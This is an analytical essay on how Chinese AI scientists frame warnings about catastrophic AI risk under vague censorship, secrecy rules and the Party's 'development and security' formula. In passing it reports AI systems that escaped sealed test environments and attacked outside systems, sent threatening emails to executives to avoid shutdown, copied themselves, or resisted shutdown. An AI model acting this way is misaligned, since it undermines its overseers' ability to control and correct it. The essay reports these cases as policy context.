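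An official could still use a rule about technology to punish a scientist for an opinion. A professor who told a London audience how an unreleased Chinese model had evaded its safety controls might be accused of exporting technical information. That accusation would be much harder to make against someone who had only said that AI might end humanity.

### Secrecy law

China's secrecy law requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. A 2024 revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning unclassified information that could do some harm if it got out. The boundary of what counts as secret is uncertain for AI companies. dev.ua reported that the DeepSeek passports were held to protect information that might amount to commercial "or even state secrets".

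This uncertainty can extend to which documents a scholar may safely collect. In 2001 the Chinese authorities arrested two sociologists based abroad, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, and accused them of spying by collecting "internal" documents. China has many grades of internal document, and bookshops openly sold some of them. Other scholars routinely used such material without trouble.

Secrecy probably limits what evidence AI scientists can present more than what conclusions they can state. A general warning about losing control of AI contains nothing secret. Test results from an unreleased model or records of a laboratory accident would make the warning far more persuasive, but an employer or ministry could plausibly classify them.

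### Removal of online content

The Cyberspace Administration and the platforms it supervises decide what stays online, and their written standards are broad. China Media Project describes short-video rules issued by an association of internet and broadcasting companies, which is formally an industry body but is directly involved in controlling content. The rules list 21 categories of harmful material, including anything "harmful to the national image", and end with a catch-all for other violations. Under such a list, it is safer for a platform employee to delete too much than too little.

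A lecture about human extinction doesn't clearly fall under any of the categories that China Media Project names. A video accusing a named Chinese company of building a dangerous model would be easier to remove, because a moderator could call it harmful to the national image. This is a guess about how moderators might apply the rule to AI.

### Why vague limits work

A scientist cannot tell from the rules what is safe to say, because the rules are too vague. Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, explained why this vagueness suits the authorities in his 2002 essay *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, available on ChinaFile. Soviet censors worked from handbooks of forbidden phrases, but the Chinese Communist Party preferred to make writers and editors judge the risk for themselves. Link compares the Party's power to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier above a room. The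 snake rarely moves, but the people below keep adjusting what they do.

Self-censorship means leaving something unsaid from fear of consequences, without having been ordered to. Link describes this fear as a dull wariness, rather than panic, that people get used to until it seems normal. Real punishments, from losing a job to imprisonment and execution, sustain the wariness, but most censorship involves only the thought of them.

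Link gives four reasons why a vague accusation is more useful to the state than a clear one. It frightens more people, because anyone might be guilty of the same thing. It makes each of them cautious about more of their behaviour. It helps the police extract new information during an interrogation, because suspects have to guess what they did wrong. When Li Shaomin asked why he was under arrest, his captors answered that he knew the reason. Finally, it lets leaders pick a target for private reasons and find a legal justification afterwards. In the summer after the two sociologists' arrests, one young professor overseas cancelled a research trip to China because she did not know which subjects were dangerous. She studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, and did not think that her own subject was dangerous.

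Much of this evidence is anecdotal, as Link admits. Scholars dislike confessing to self-censorship and may not notice it in themselves. Link has also been banned from mainland China since 1996, according to The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025), and was describing the country under an earlier leader, Jiang Zemin. He observed in the essay that scholars could write more or less as they chose in academic journals, because these had few readers, as long as they did not confront the top leadership. In a Wilson Center collection, Link and Madsen likewise describe academic discussion as much freer than public argument. By that standard, using the word "catastrophic" was safer in the 2021 journal paper than it would have been on a stage at the World AI Conference.

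When limits on speech are vague, people try to work out where those limits are. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) note that punishment, imprisonment and violence affect far fewer than 1 per cent of Chinese journalists and lawyers, and ask why the rest comply. Part of their answer is control parables, "stories about transgression that counsel caution and restrict political possibilities". Somebody gets into trouble, nobody knows exactly why, and colleagues settle on an explanation that becomes a lesson for everyone else. These explanations are speculative and often start with ordinary members of a profession rather than with officials. According to Stern and Hassid, ambiguous new regulations also give rise to control parables. The parables seldom appear online, because few people want to discuss a crackdown where the government may be watching.

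This could happen among AI researchers. Suppose immigration officers turn back a professor at the airport a month after she spoke on a panel about extinction. The reason may be a missing form or her consulting work for a chip company, and under Order 841 she might never find out. Her colleagues blame the panel, and the next two people its organisers invite say they are busy. No official has forbidden anyone to speak, but a foreign observer would see fewer warnings and might conclude that the government had ordered scientists to be quiet, or that they had lost interest.

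Such stories can also encourage people to take risks. Yao returned to the World AI Conference two years after his speech about elimination. A younger scientist could reasonably take his return as a sign that the subject is safe to discuss, at least for Yao.

### How research on the origin of COVID-19 closed

The limits can also change quickly. In February 2020, David Hui, a respiratory specialist in Hong Kong, and colleagues from mainland China wrote a clinical analysis of COVID-19 patients for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Hui was still revising the draft at 3 a.m. on the day it was due, and the team submitted it by midday. "There was completely no restriction at all," he told CNN, in a report KVIA carried as *Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research, amid US-China row on virus origin*.

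From late January 2020, Chinese researchers published findings about the first Covid-19 patients in leading foreign journals. Some of these findings, including when the virus began to spread between people, cast doubt on the government's account of the outbreak. The virus's origin had also become a diplomatic dispute. In March, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry promoted a theory that the American military had brought it to Wuhan.

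On 25 March the cabinet's task force on the epidemic held a meeting that led to new instructions. Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Strict Curbs on Coronavirus Research* identifies the part of the task force that met as its team for managing public opinion. The Ministry of Education's science department then issued a directive under which a paper on the origin of the virus had to pass through several stages:

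1. The university's academic committee reviewed it.
2. The university sent it to the science department of the Ministry of Education.
3. The department forwarded it to the task force under the State Council.
4. The authors could submit it to a journal only after the task force had replied to the university.

Other papers on COVID-19 needed only the university committee's approval, but the committee had to consider both the work's academic value and whether the "timing for publishing" was right. Jung (2020) reports in *China censors research on coronavirus origins* that a notice from a university in Wuhan instead required approval from the Ministry of Science and Technology for papers on the virus's origins. The ministry had already told researchers on 3 April to report coronavirus findings within three days or "be terminated", according to Fox News' *China censoring research on COVID-19 origins*.

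The directive became public when Fudan University in Shanghai posted it on its website one Friday in April. When CNN called the number at the end of the notice, an education ministry employee confirmed that it was genuine and said it was an internal document, and the page disappeared within hours.

*China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research* (Silver and Cyranoski, 2020) reports that some scientists welcomed the vetting because it could keep poor papers out of print, while others feared an attempt to control information. Chinese medical journals already required several layers of approval before the pandemic. An editor at one of them told CNN that COVID-19 papers, like those on other "major topics", had always needed clearance from three levels of organisations. The new step was central approval before a paper could be submitted to any journal, including a foreign one.

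Later investigations by the Associated Press found that the state's control extended beyond the directive and that informal pressure had begun months before it. Leaked documents described in IBJ's *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins* show that the government gave researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars in grants to look for the origin, while the task force, on direct orders from Xi, controlled what they could publish. As early as 6 January 2020, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus and forbade researchers to work with him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Four years later, ABC News' *Toxic* described closed laboratories, broken collaborations and researchers whom the authorities would not let leave China.

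Formal controls went from no vetting of Hui's paper to central approval of origin papers in about two months. Someone relying on published rules would have missed the January pressure, and might have missed the directive too if one university had not made a mistake.

### What could close AI risk

The origin of COVID-19 became sensitive because it involved blame. An honest answer might have shown that officials had failed, and foreign governments were waiting to use it. Catastrophic AI risk does not currently involve blame in this way, because it concerns a future event that could start in any country. Chinese officials themselves list dangers from AI, so a professor who adds loss of control to the list is not accusing anyone.

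A serious accident involving a Chinese AI system could change that. Investigators would ask which laboratory built the system, who approved its release and whether anyone ignored a warning, and their findings might embarrass a company that the leadership had praised. The state could respond as it did in the COVID-19 directive, sending papers about the accident to a central task force while requiring only a university's approval for general papers on AI safety. Yao might then still be free to talk about AI's risk to humanity, but not about the accident.

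Foreign use of the warnings might have a similar effect. If American officials quoted Chinese scientists to justify export controls or to demand that China halt a project, the scientists' warnings would become evidence for the American side of a dispute. A scientist who argued that nobody should trust a one-party state with superintelligent machines would be challenging Party rule. Censors block such challenges, as Li Shao explains in *Dilemma of Criticism*. The argument's technical merits would not protect it from censorship.

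Organising independently may be the most dangerous step a scientist can take. Link recalls that in the 1980s the Party promoted *qigong*, a set of traditional breathing exercises, as a source of national pride and gave it an official association. In the 1990s some masters built their own organisations outside Party control, and the authorities began to treat qigong as an "evil cult", though the exercises were largely the same. By this standard, China's AI safety association is safe because the state supervises every institution in it, but a national network of worried researchers with its own members and money would not be, even if it made the same statements.

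### Whether anyone has been punished

None of the reports on the restrictions of 2025 and 2026 names a scientist whom the state punished for warning about AI catastrophe. But the reporters were investigating leaks and travel, not whether scientists had suffered for their opinions. The careers of the best-known speakers are better evidence. Yao and Zeng were still addressing large public events in China in July 2026, and Zeng's move to Renmin University does not look like a punishment.

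This is good evidence against the idea that one alarming speech ends a prominent scientist's career, but much weaker evidence that speaking is safe. Suppose that all seven of the leading figures have escaped punishment, and that each independently ran a 10 per cent risk of it. The chance of all seven escaping would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. If each had run a 30 per cent risk, the chance would be about 8 per cent. So if none of the seven has been punished, the risk is probably not high, but it could still be large enough to deter a cautious person.

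The seven are also unrepresentative. They are famous and well connected, and people know their names partly because they have kept speaking. A junior researcher who lost a grant after one blunt talk in 2022 would not be on a list of Chinese scientists who warn about AI. Some penalties also leave no public trace, especially an unexplained exit ban or being passed over for an appointment. Link describes Chinese visitors from abroad whom the police threatened over tea and told not to mention the threats. At least one of them still obeyed after returning to the West.

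Punishments would be rare whether scientists were free to speak or too afraid to say anything that would be punished. Several scientists have talked openly about extinction, so fear has clearly not stopped discussion of that subject. It may still have stopped discussion of narrower ones, such as the conduct of particular Chinese laboratories, and a lack of punishments would not rule that out.

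## How warnings are worded to fit the policy of development and security

Chinese scientists usually tie their warnings about AI to the Party's rule that officials must pursue development and security together, which applies to almost every field of policy. Officials often add that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A scientist who uses this language is hard to accuse of disloyalty, but the language also makes some remedies easy to recommend and others awkward.

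### The formula

The usual Chinese formula is 统筹发展和安全 (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*). *Tongchou* means planning several things as a whole, so the phrase implies that a competent official can have both development and security. A common variant, 发展和安全并重, gives them equal weight. The Party did not devise either phrase for AI. Xi Jinping set out the idea in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new national security commission, when he called development the foundation of security and security a condition of development. His "holistic" approach to national security extended the term to the economy, culture, technology and the environment, and made political security the basis of the rest. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 devoted a part to the formula.

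The addition is 不发展是最大的不安全, literally "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Sheehan calls it a long-standing Party phrase and says that scholars and policy advisers often use it when they discuss AI. The basic formula treats development and security as equals, but the addition gives development priority if they conflict.

Official writers also argue for safety, though less strongly, on the grounds that development needs it. On 1 December 2026, the *People's Daily* article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* described safety and controllability as an increasingly important precondition for AI's high-quality development.

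Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 followed the same pattern. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and called for timely improvements to the measures against loss of control. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, said that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting it in shackles. It added that governance must advance a step whenever the technology does, which means the technology moves first.

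Scientists can use the language of development and security to ask for safety research funding, tests before release, emergency plans, new laws and a rule that people keep the final say, because all of these can be described as ways to make development more reliable. Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" and Huang Tiejun's advice to strengthen the shield while leaving the spear sharp fit this language almost perfectly. Scientists have a much harder time asking China to stop, to wait for a proof of safety that may never come, or to accept that the Americans will develop more powerful AI first.

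Officials also describe security as a baseline (底线), a minimum that nobody should go below. A bolder scientist could therefore argue, entirely in official words, that a system people cannot control fails the minimum and should not go on sale. This argument is more useful against the release of a particular model than against a whole field that the leadership has made a national priority.

### Chen Yixin's essay

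Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used this language at length in an article published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration manages. His title, roughly "Build a solid security barrier for AI and promote its healthy, orderly development", contains both halves of the formula. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives the title in Chinese, and *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the article's opening. Chen starts with Xi's instructions and AI's status as a strategic industry, and calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline.

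Then he lists six risks. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives them in Chinese, in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply among a population in which more than 500 million people use AI products.
2. Cyberattacks. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can now find software flaws in bulk and link them into an attack automatically.
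3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies collect data with AI tools, while Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign products. Outsiders can also take over open-source AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer.
4. Technological monopoly. Countries with an advantage in AI restrict exports and control standards in the name of national security.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions may worsen bias and leave nobody clearly responsible for harm.
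6. War. Armies that use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will control the battlefield, for which Chen cites the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

None of the six dangers Chen lists is loss of human control. Nearly all of them come from people using AI, most often foreigners. The fifth includes faults in AI itself, but these are bias and opacity. The order of the list is weaker evidence of Chen's priorities, because political security has been the root of the holistic approach since 2014, and a security minister would probably put it first in an essay about food or shipping as well.

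Chen's remedies also fit the policy of development and security. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists better coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, faster legislation, and more research into computing chips and software. The last of these would address AI's risks partly by building more AI capability. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026), a second-hand account, adds that Chen wanted tighter Party control and government oversight. He did not propose slower development. The essay appeared a day after Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, published an appeal about AI advancing faster than its safeguards. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*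 (2026) found no mention in the essay of American companies' calls to slow down, and no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

Other officials do talk about loss of control. Twelve days before Chen's essay appeared, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration named five AI risks at a press conference, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The second included "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险), which Wang said called for a high degree of vigilance. Wang cited recent safety tests at several technology giants in which AI agents had escaped sealed environments and attacked real outside systems. The fifth risk was American-style "technological hegemony", much like Chen's fourth.

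Two parts of the government therefore produced different lists within two weeks, and the security minister's list appeared in the internet regulator's own magazine. A scientist who warns of runaway AI can quote Wang almost word for word. Chen's essay is less directly useful to that scientist, but nothing in it forbids the subject.

### The same warning in Chinese and English

If scientists said one thing at home and another abroad, the difference should show in their wording. Few of their warnings have domestic and foreign versions similar enough to check for this, so the comparison below also includes some official and company texts.

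| Text | Chinese | English | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 安全风险 | "security risks" | An English reader may expect a paper about hackers |
| Safety pledge by 17 companies, December 2024 | 人工智能安全 | "AI safety and security" | One Chinese word becomes two English ones |
| Zeng in Beijing, 2026, and at the United Nations, 2023 | 人类灭绝 | "human extinction" | Nothing |
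| Xi's conference speech, July 2026 | 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always remain under human control" | Nothing |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Names two American models | "Some countries and organizations" | The models' names disappear |

Zeng provides the best test of whether warnings are softened for Chinese readers, because he spoke of extinction both to the Security Council in 2023 and in Beijing in 2026. In English he added that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. The claim of extinction was not softened for readers at home. The Shanghai site Guancha used 灭绝, the ordinary Chinese word for extinction, in the headline of its report on the Beijing speech.

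The contrast is less clear between the 2021 paper and the article that Yao and Xue wrote with foreign colleagues, because both describe a disaster in strong terms and treat human control as at stake. Gao, Huang and their co-authors called the default result of runaway self-improvement catastrophic. Yao and Xue's article, first released in October 2023, warned in English of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", as Sheehan quotes it.

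The two texts differ more in what they recommend. The Chinese paper recommends technical countermeasures. The English article recommends that large technology companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that governments be prepared to halt the development of systems that show worrying capabilities. The second of these recommendations is the one that the formula makes awkward. But the two texts have different authors, and the English article's Western co-authors may have supplied that recommendation, so the contrast does not prove that Yao or Xue would have dropped it from a Chinese article.

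Deception is harder to trace across the two languages. In March 2024, Yao and other Chinese scientists joined foreign colleagues in Beijing in recommending red lines that AI should not cross, including deceiving its designers or regulators. Six months later, a Chinese AI safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance warned that a future system might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. Those dangers resemble other red lines in the scientists' statement. The Straits Times' account of the framework does not mention deception, although Wang's agents that evaded safety boundaries come close to it.

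The London statement of April 2026 puts hostile use first and leaves loss of control until near the end. There is little reason to think this order was chosen to suit Chinese readers, because the foreign participants signed the statement too, although Chinese officials also tend to put hostile use first.

Officials also edit for their audiences. Chen's Chinese essay opens with the Party's Central Committee and names Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and the war with Iran. *China Daily*'s English summary mentions none of these and leaves the remedies to government departments. Some of the difference may just be shortening. But the summary doesn't mention a fear of extinction either, and an English article about a minister's warnings on AI would have been a good place to do so if the aim had been to impress foreigners with China's concern.

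### Whether the wording is only packaging

One view is that the formula changes how a warning is presented but not its substance. Authors in many countries open grant applications with the funder's priorities before turning to their own work, and Chinese readers are used to skipping such openings. The texts above give this view some support, because the frightening part of the warning is still there. Zeng could say "extinction" openly in Beijing, and Gao and Huang used "catastrophic" in a Chinese-language publication when officials rarely discussed the danger.

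A warning that AI could kill everyone does not by itself tell anyone what to do. Combined with the premise that failing to develop is the greatest threat of all, it can only lead to a recommendation to develop more carefully. Suppose a scientist raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. A listener free to weigh that risk against AI's benefits might go from accepting it to demanding a halt. A listener who accepts the premise could ask for a larger safety budget but not a halt, however high the estimate, because they already consider stopping the greatest danger.

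Many of the warnings are conditional, which suits this policy. Yao said that people would be eliminated "if we don't do anything", and Gao and Huang warn of catastrophe unless there are sufficient countermeasures. Both warnings imply a need for more work. Zeng's claim that no AI will ever be mathematically safe has no such condition, and it implies that no amount of research would remove the danger completely. If security really is a baseline, a reader could conclude that some systems should never exist, without Zeng having to say so.

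Not every scientist who uses the formula of "development and security" privately wants to call for a halt. Gao regards AGI as a distant possibility, and Huang may simply think that powerful AI is a good thing to have. Many Western researchers who worry about extinction also oppose a pause. Scientists who already believe in developing AI carefully can use the formula without compromising their views, and it may accurately summarize them.

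The development and security formula affects the remedies scientists propose more than how they describe the danger. Foreign readers can take a Chinese scientist's technical claim more or less at face value, but they should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from the lack of a call for a slowdown, because a scientist who wanted one and a scientist who didn't would often write the same paragraph.

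### The dispute over official *anquan*

Specialists disagree about how much of this official vocabulary is about catastrophe. After Beijing announced a global plan for governing AI in July 2025, China Media Project objected to a growing belief among Western researchers that China's idea of AI safety was converging with theirs. It said that Sheehan, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had encouraged this belief. Singer had treated the companies' pledge of December 2024 as evidence of a surprising consensus on safeguards.

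The article compared the pledge with a standard the Cyberspace Administration released three months after it. Under the standard, developers have to protect against 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge had contributed to the standard, so they presumably knew what the regulator meant by *anquan* when they promised it.

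China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some but added official talking points. The model from Zhipu, a company that regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

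These tests are good evidence of what a company must do before it can launch a chatbot in China. They are much weaker evidence about whether the government fears loss of control, because a government that censors answers about Taiwan could also worry about an AI escaping, and a list of 31 risks could include both. The article does show that foreign readers cannot assume *anquan* in a Chinese pledge refers to the dangers they themselves fear.

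Other analysts point to texts that are plainly about dangerous AI and not about rumours. After the Party decision of July 2024, Sheehan found a *People's Daily* commentary calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The framework issued that September described an AI that might compete with humans for control, so its meaning did not depend on the word *anquan*. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 edition added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", and an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was about threats to human survival.

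Samm Sacks, in a *Financial Times* column of November 2026 that Al Bayan published in Arabic, replied to the broader claim that American researchers want to save humanity while China wants only to save the Party. Sacks accepted much of the sceptics' evidence, including that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese regulation, that the 2023 rules on generative AI require socialist values, and that Chen's essay describes a "cognitive war" against the system. But a report linked to the Cyberspace Administration, published in the same month as Chen's essay, covered frontier AI risks ranging from attacks on power and transport to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Sacks thought a reader might at first mistake it for an American or European memo. The report called for evaluations before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and accompanied a new framework from China's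 main standards body that dealt with agents resisting shutdown.

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of document. China Media Project's best evidence comes from a standard that companies must meet to put a product on the market, while most of the passages on loss of control come from frameworks, reports and speeches. The sceptics have the stronger case about what the state enforces, but a weaker one about what officials think about, and that second case has weakened further since 2025. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents fall between these two kinds of document. They list "operational loss of control" among the risks, and under them developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and users should keep the final decision. A binding rule that kept a model off the market because it had evaded shutdown in a test would do more to settle the argument than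 another framework.

The change in official language has made the subject safer for scientists to discuss. In 2021 Gao and Huang had few official phrases for a machine that escapes human control, but a scientist who said the same today could cite the regulator and the president. This also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a scientist is expressing a personal conviction or repeating official language.

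### How Western scientists address their own governments

American warnings are also worded to suit their audience. In Washington, a common objection to any slowdown is that China would take the lead, and a headline in The Straits Times describes President Trump brushing off "AI doomsaying" to protect America's advantage. Amodei's appeal in September proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, according to Business Standard. That wording implies to American officials that some caution need not help China. China's *Global Times* called it a Cold War tactic.

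Anyone who wants a government to act has good reason to start from what it already wants, and Chinese scientists do something similar when they present safety as part of development. But leaving out that reassurance is riskier in China than in the United States. An American professor who says that the United States should stop building advanced AI whatever China does will probably lose the attention of the White House, while a Chinese professor who says the same of China has contradicted the Party and could face much more serious consequences.

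## What the scientists leave unsaid

In their warnings, the seven scientists described above attribute the danger to AI in general, to people who misuse it, or to nobody in particular. They barely mention the Party, the Chinese military or Chinese AI companies. Some foreign readers conclude that the scientists are afraid or under orders, and that their warnings are less independent than they look.

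### The argument from silence

Inferring fear from an omission takes four premises:

1. The subject matters to the risk that the speaker describes.
2. Foreign colleagues who describe the same risk discuss the subject.
3. The speaker knows about it.
4. Fear or instruction explains the omission better than anything else does.

The argument also relies on the assumption that the scientist has kept quiet, which is hard to confirm from abroad. Xue and Zeng both advise the state, so either could have objected to a policy in a meeting with no public record.

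How much a risk matters to a scientist depends partly on how they expect AI to develop. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" describes the Party as a threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". That fear is most pressing if one country suddenly acquires far more capable systems than the rest. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. A scientist who expects that has less reason to discuss a sudden seizure of power. This reasoning doesn't apply to surveillance, which works with existing AI.

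Comparing Chinese scientists with their foreign colleagues is often unfair. Amodei runs no risk at home by attacking the Chinese government. A Chinese scientist who doesn't criticise the Party is more like a Western scientist who doesn't criticise their own government or employer, which also happens. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their shares. But when an OpenAI employee kept quiet, a professor or a journalist could still make the criticism, whereas in China they would answer to the Party too.

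Lack of expertise explains missing details better than it explains missing subjects. Yao made his name in the theory of computation and may know nothing about the army's targeting software beyond what newspapers report. But he has also talked about the elimination of humanity, on which nobody is an expert, so he evidently doesn't limit himself to what he can prove.

Fear is a plausible explanation, because limits on speech are vague enough that even pessimism can violate them. *China Punishes 'Excessively Pessimistic' Social Media Users* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the authorities were punishing people for excessive pessimism online. But there are other explanations. An audience at an AI conference may want to hear about AI rather than politics. Some scientists may approve of Party rule and see no danger in strengthening it. Others may raise only the issues on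 which they expect to make progress. A professor who gets ten minutes with a minister could talk about emergency shutdown rules, which the minister might accept, or police surveillance, which the minister will not discuss. Choosing the shutdown rules doesn't make the professor's concern about them less sincere, but it is still evidence of a limit on speech, because the professor chose with the Party's likely reaction in mind.

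Silence about a subject is stronger evidence of fear the more often an unafraid speaker would raise it. Suppose a computer scientist with nothing to fear would mention state surveillance in one of every ten talks on catastrophic risk. The chance of twenty talks without a mention would be 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent, so the silence would be only modest evidence of fear. If the scientist would mention it in one talk out of three, the chance would fall to about 0.03 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate, even for Western scientists, and one person's talks tend to resemble each other, which weakens the evidence further.

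### Four subjects that rarely come up

The argument is strongest for the Party's use of AI to hold power. The Carnegie Endowment gives an example of what concerns foreign researchers. After a clip of Xi mentioning people living to 150 spread abroad, officials suppressed discussion of it in China. A joke about immortality that one WeChat user sent to a colleague disappeared from the sender's phone and never arrived. Anyone who worries about who controls AI has reason to discuss such a system, and every Chinese computer scientist must know about it. Yet none of the seven scientists discusses it in the warnings described here. Fear probably explains much of this silence, since censors remove challenges to the Party's primacy whatever their technical merits, but a scientist who supports the system would also be silent.

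Some public discussion of mass surveillance is possible in China. Officials list privacy among the risks of AI, and in 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, publicly opposed a plan to use facial recognition in the Beijing subway. But Lao's objection concerned ordinary passengers. Surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, would be far harder to raise. China Media Project found that sample questions for testing chatbots put even efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity". The seven scientists could probably criticise the use of cameras in a shopping centre, but they may not think it has much to do with human extinction.

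Silence about the Chinese military's own AI is much weaker evidence. People who work on military systems cannot lawfully describe them, and other scientists know little about them. An American with a security clearance would be just as quiet. Scientists could still discuss principles without revealing secrets. They could even cite official support for the principle that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which Xi and President Biden agreed on in November 2024. When Chen Yixin listed war among his six risks, he used a foreign conflict as his example.

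The record on safety failures at named Chinese laboratories is mixed. In June 2025 Yao warned of "existential risks" and described a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down, according to the Jamestown Foundation. His example closely resembles tests that Anthropic had published on its own Claude models. Two reasons to use a foreign example are that it offends nobody in China and that American companies have published more failures. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Companies that leave this work to others will have fewer results of their own for Yao to cite.

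In one clear exception, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had copied itself without human help in nine out of ten trials. They named the model and described the result as crossing a red line. A model from the American company Meta succeeded less often. So Chinese scientists can publish an alarming result about a Chinese product, at least in a technical paper that presents the problem as one that many models share. The Fudan paper did not accuse Alibaba's managers of negligence, so it does not show whether scientists could publish that kind of criticism.

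### Published criticism of the AI boom

Many people openly criticise China's national push to adopt AI. The main part of this push is the "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Sheehan told Thompson it was the country's biggest AI policy of recent years. If experts could not criticise AI policy at all, they would probably be especially careful about this plan.

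Economists have instead complained in detail about waste. In August 2025 Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warned that local governments were "blindly supporting" new industries with tax breaks and investment, and risked creating far too much capacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that provinces and cities need not all pursue the same projects, because duplication could leave them with bad debts. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, argued that heavy investment in AI had not shown up in productivity across the economy.

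The Jamestown Foundation, which collected these remarks, also quotes critics of AI's effect on workers. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said technological progress has no "trickle down effect" on employment. Nie Huihua of Renmin University said adopting AI benefits business owners, not workers. Some critics hold official posts in AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, called the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said large models were overhyped and a long way from being real tools of production.

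The leadership shares some of these complaints. In July 2025 Xi asked a conference on cities whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Pan's warning appeared in a Singapore newspaper a month later. But Cai and Nie had spoken before Xi, so not all the critics were repeating him. Pan's seat on a ministry committee also means that officials had asked for his advice on related subjects, so his criticism was partly invited.

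None of these critics asks the leadership to abandon "AI+". They object to duplicated projects, exaggerated claims and lost jobs, and censors tend to tolerate such complaints about performance. Nor do they connect rapid adoption with catastrophe, for example by arguing that putting AI into every factory and power station would make a loss of control harder to reverse. The Jamestown article quotes Yao and Zeng on the technology itself, not on the campaign to spread it.

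This criticism shows that Chinese experts do discuss AI policy, so avoiding the subject can't be why they are silent about the Party's power. It is less useful for judging Yao or Zeng individually, because economists who write about investment are working within their own field. Chinese political scientists would be a better comparison, because their field includes the effects of AI on one-party rule.

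### What Chinese media cut from Western essays

Attempts to measure omissions have mostly studied journalists and bloggers. For the May 2026 AI Frontiers article, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected more than 60 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years and treat competition between the United States and China as central.

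| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles | Likely readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Aschenbrenner) | An American "Manhattan Project" for AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | States deterring each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
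| "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A race to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | Risks of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

The sources included technology accounts on WeChat, financial news sites and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The author does not explain how they found or chose these sources, so the percentages may not represent Chinese media in general.

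Of the 61 primary sources, 85 per cent were neutral, meaning they took no position on what the essays said. The sources still included the essays' frightening parts. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff. But only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, nearly always in passing.

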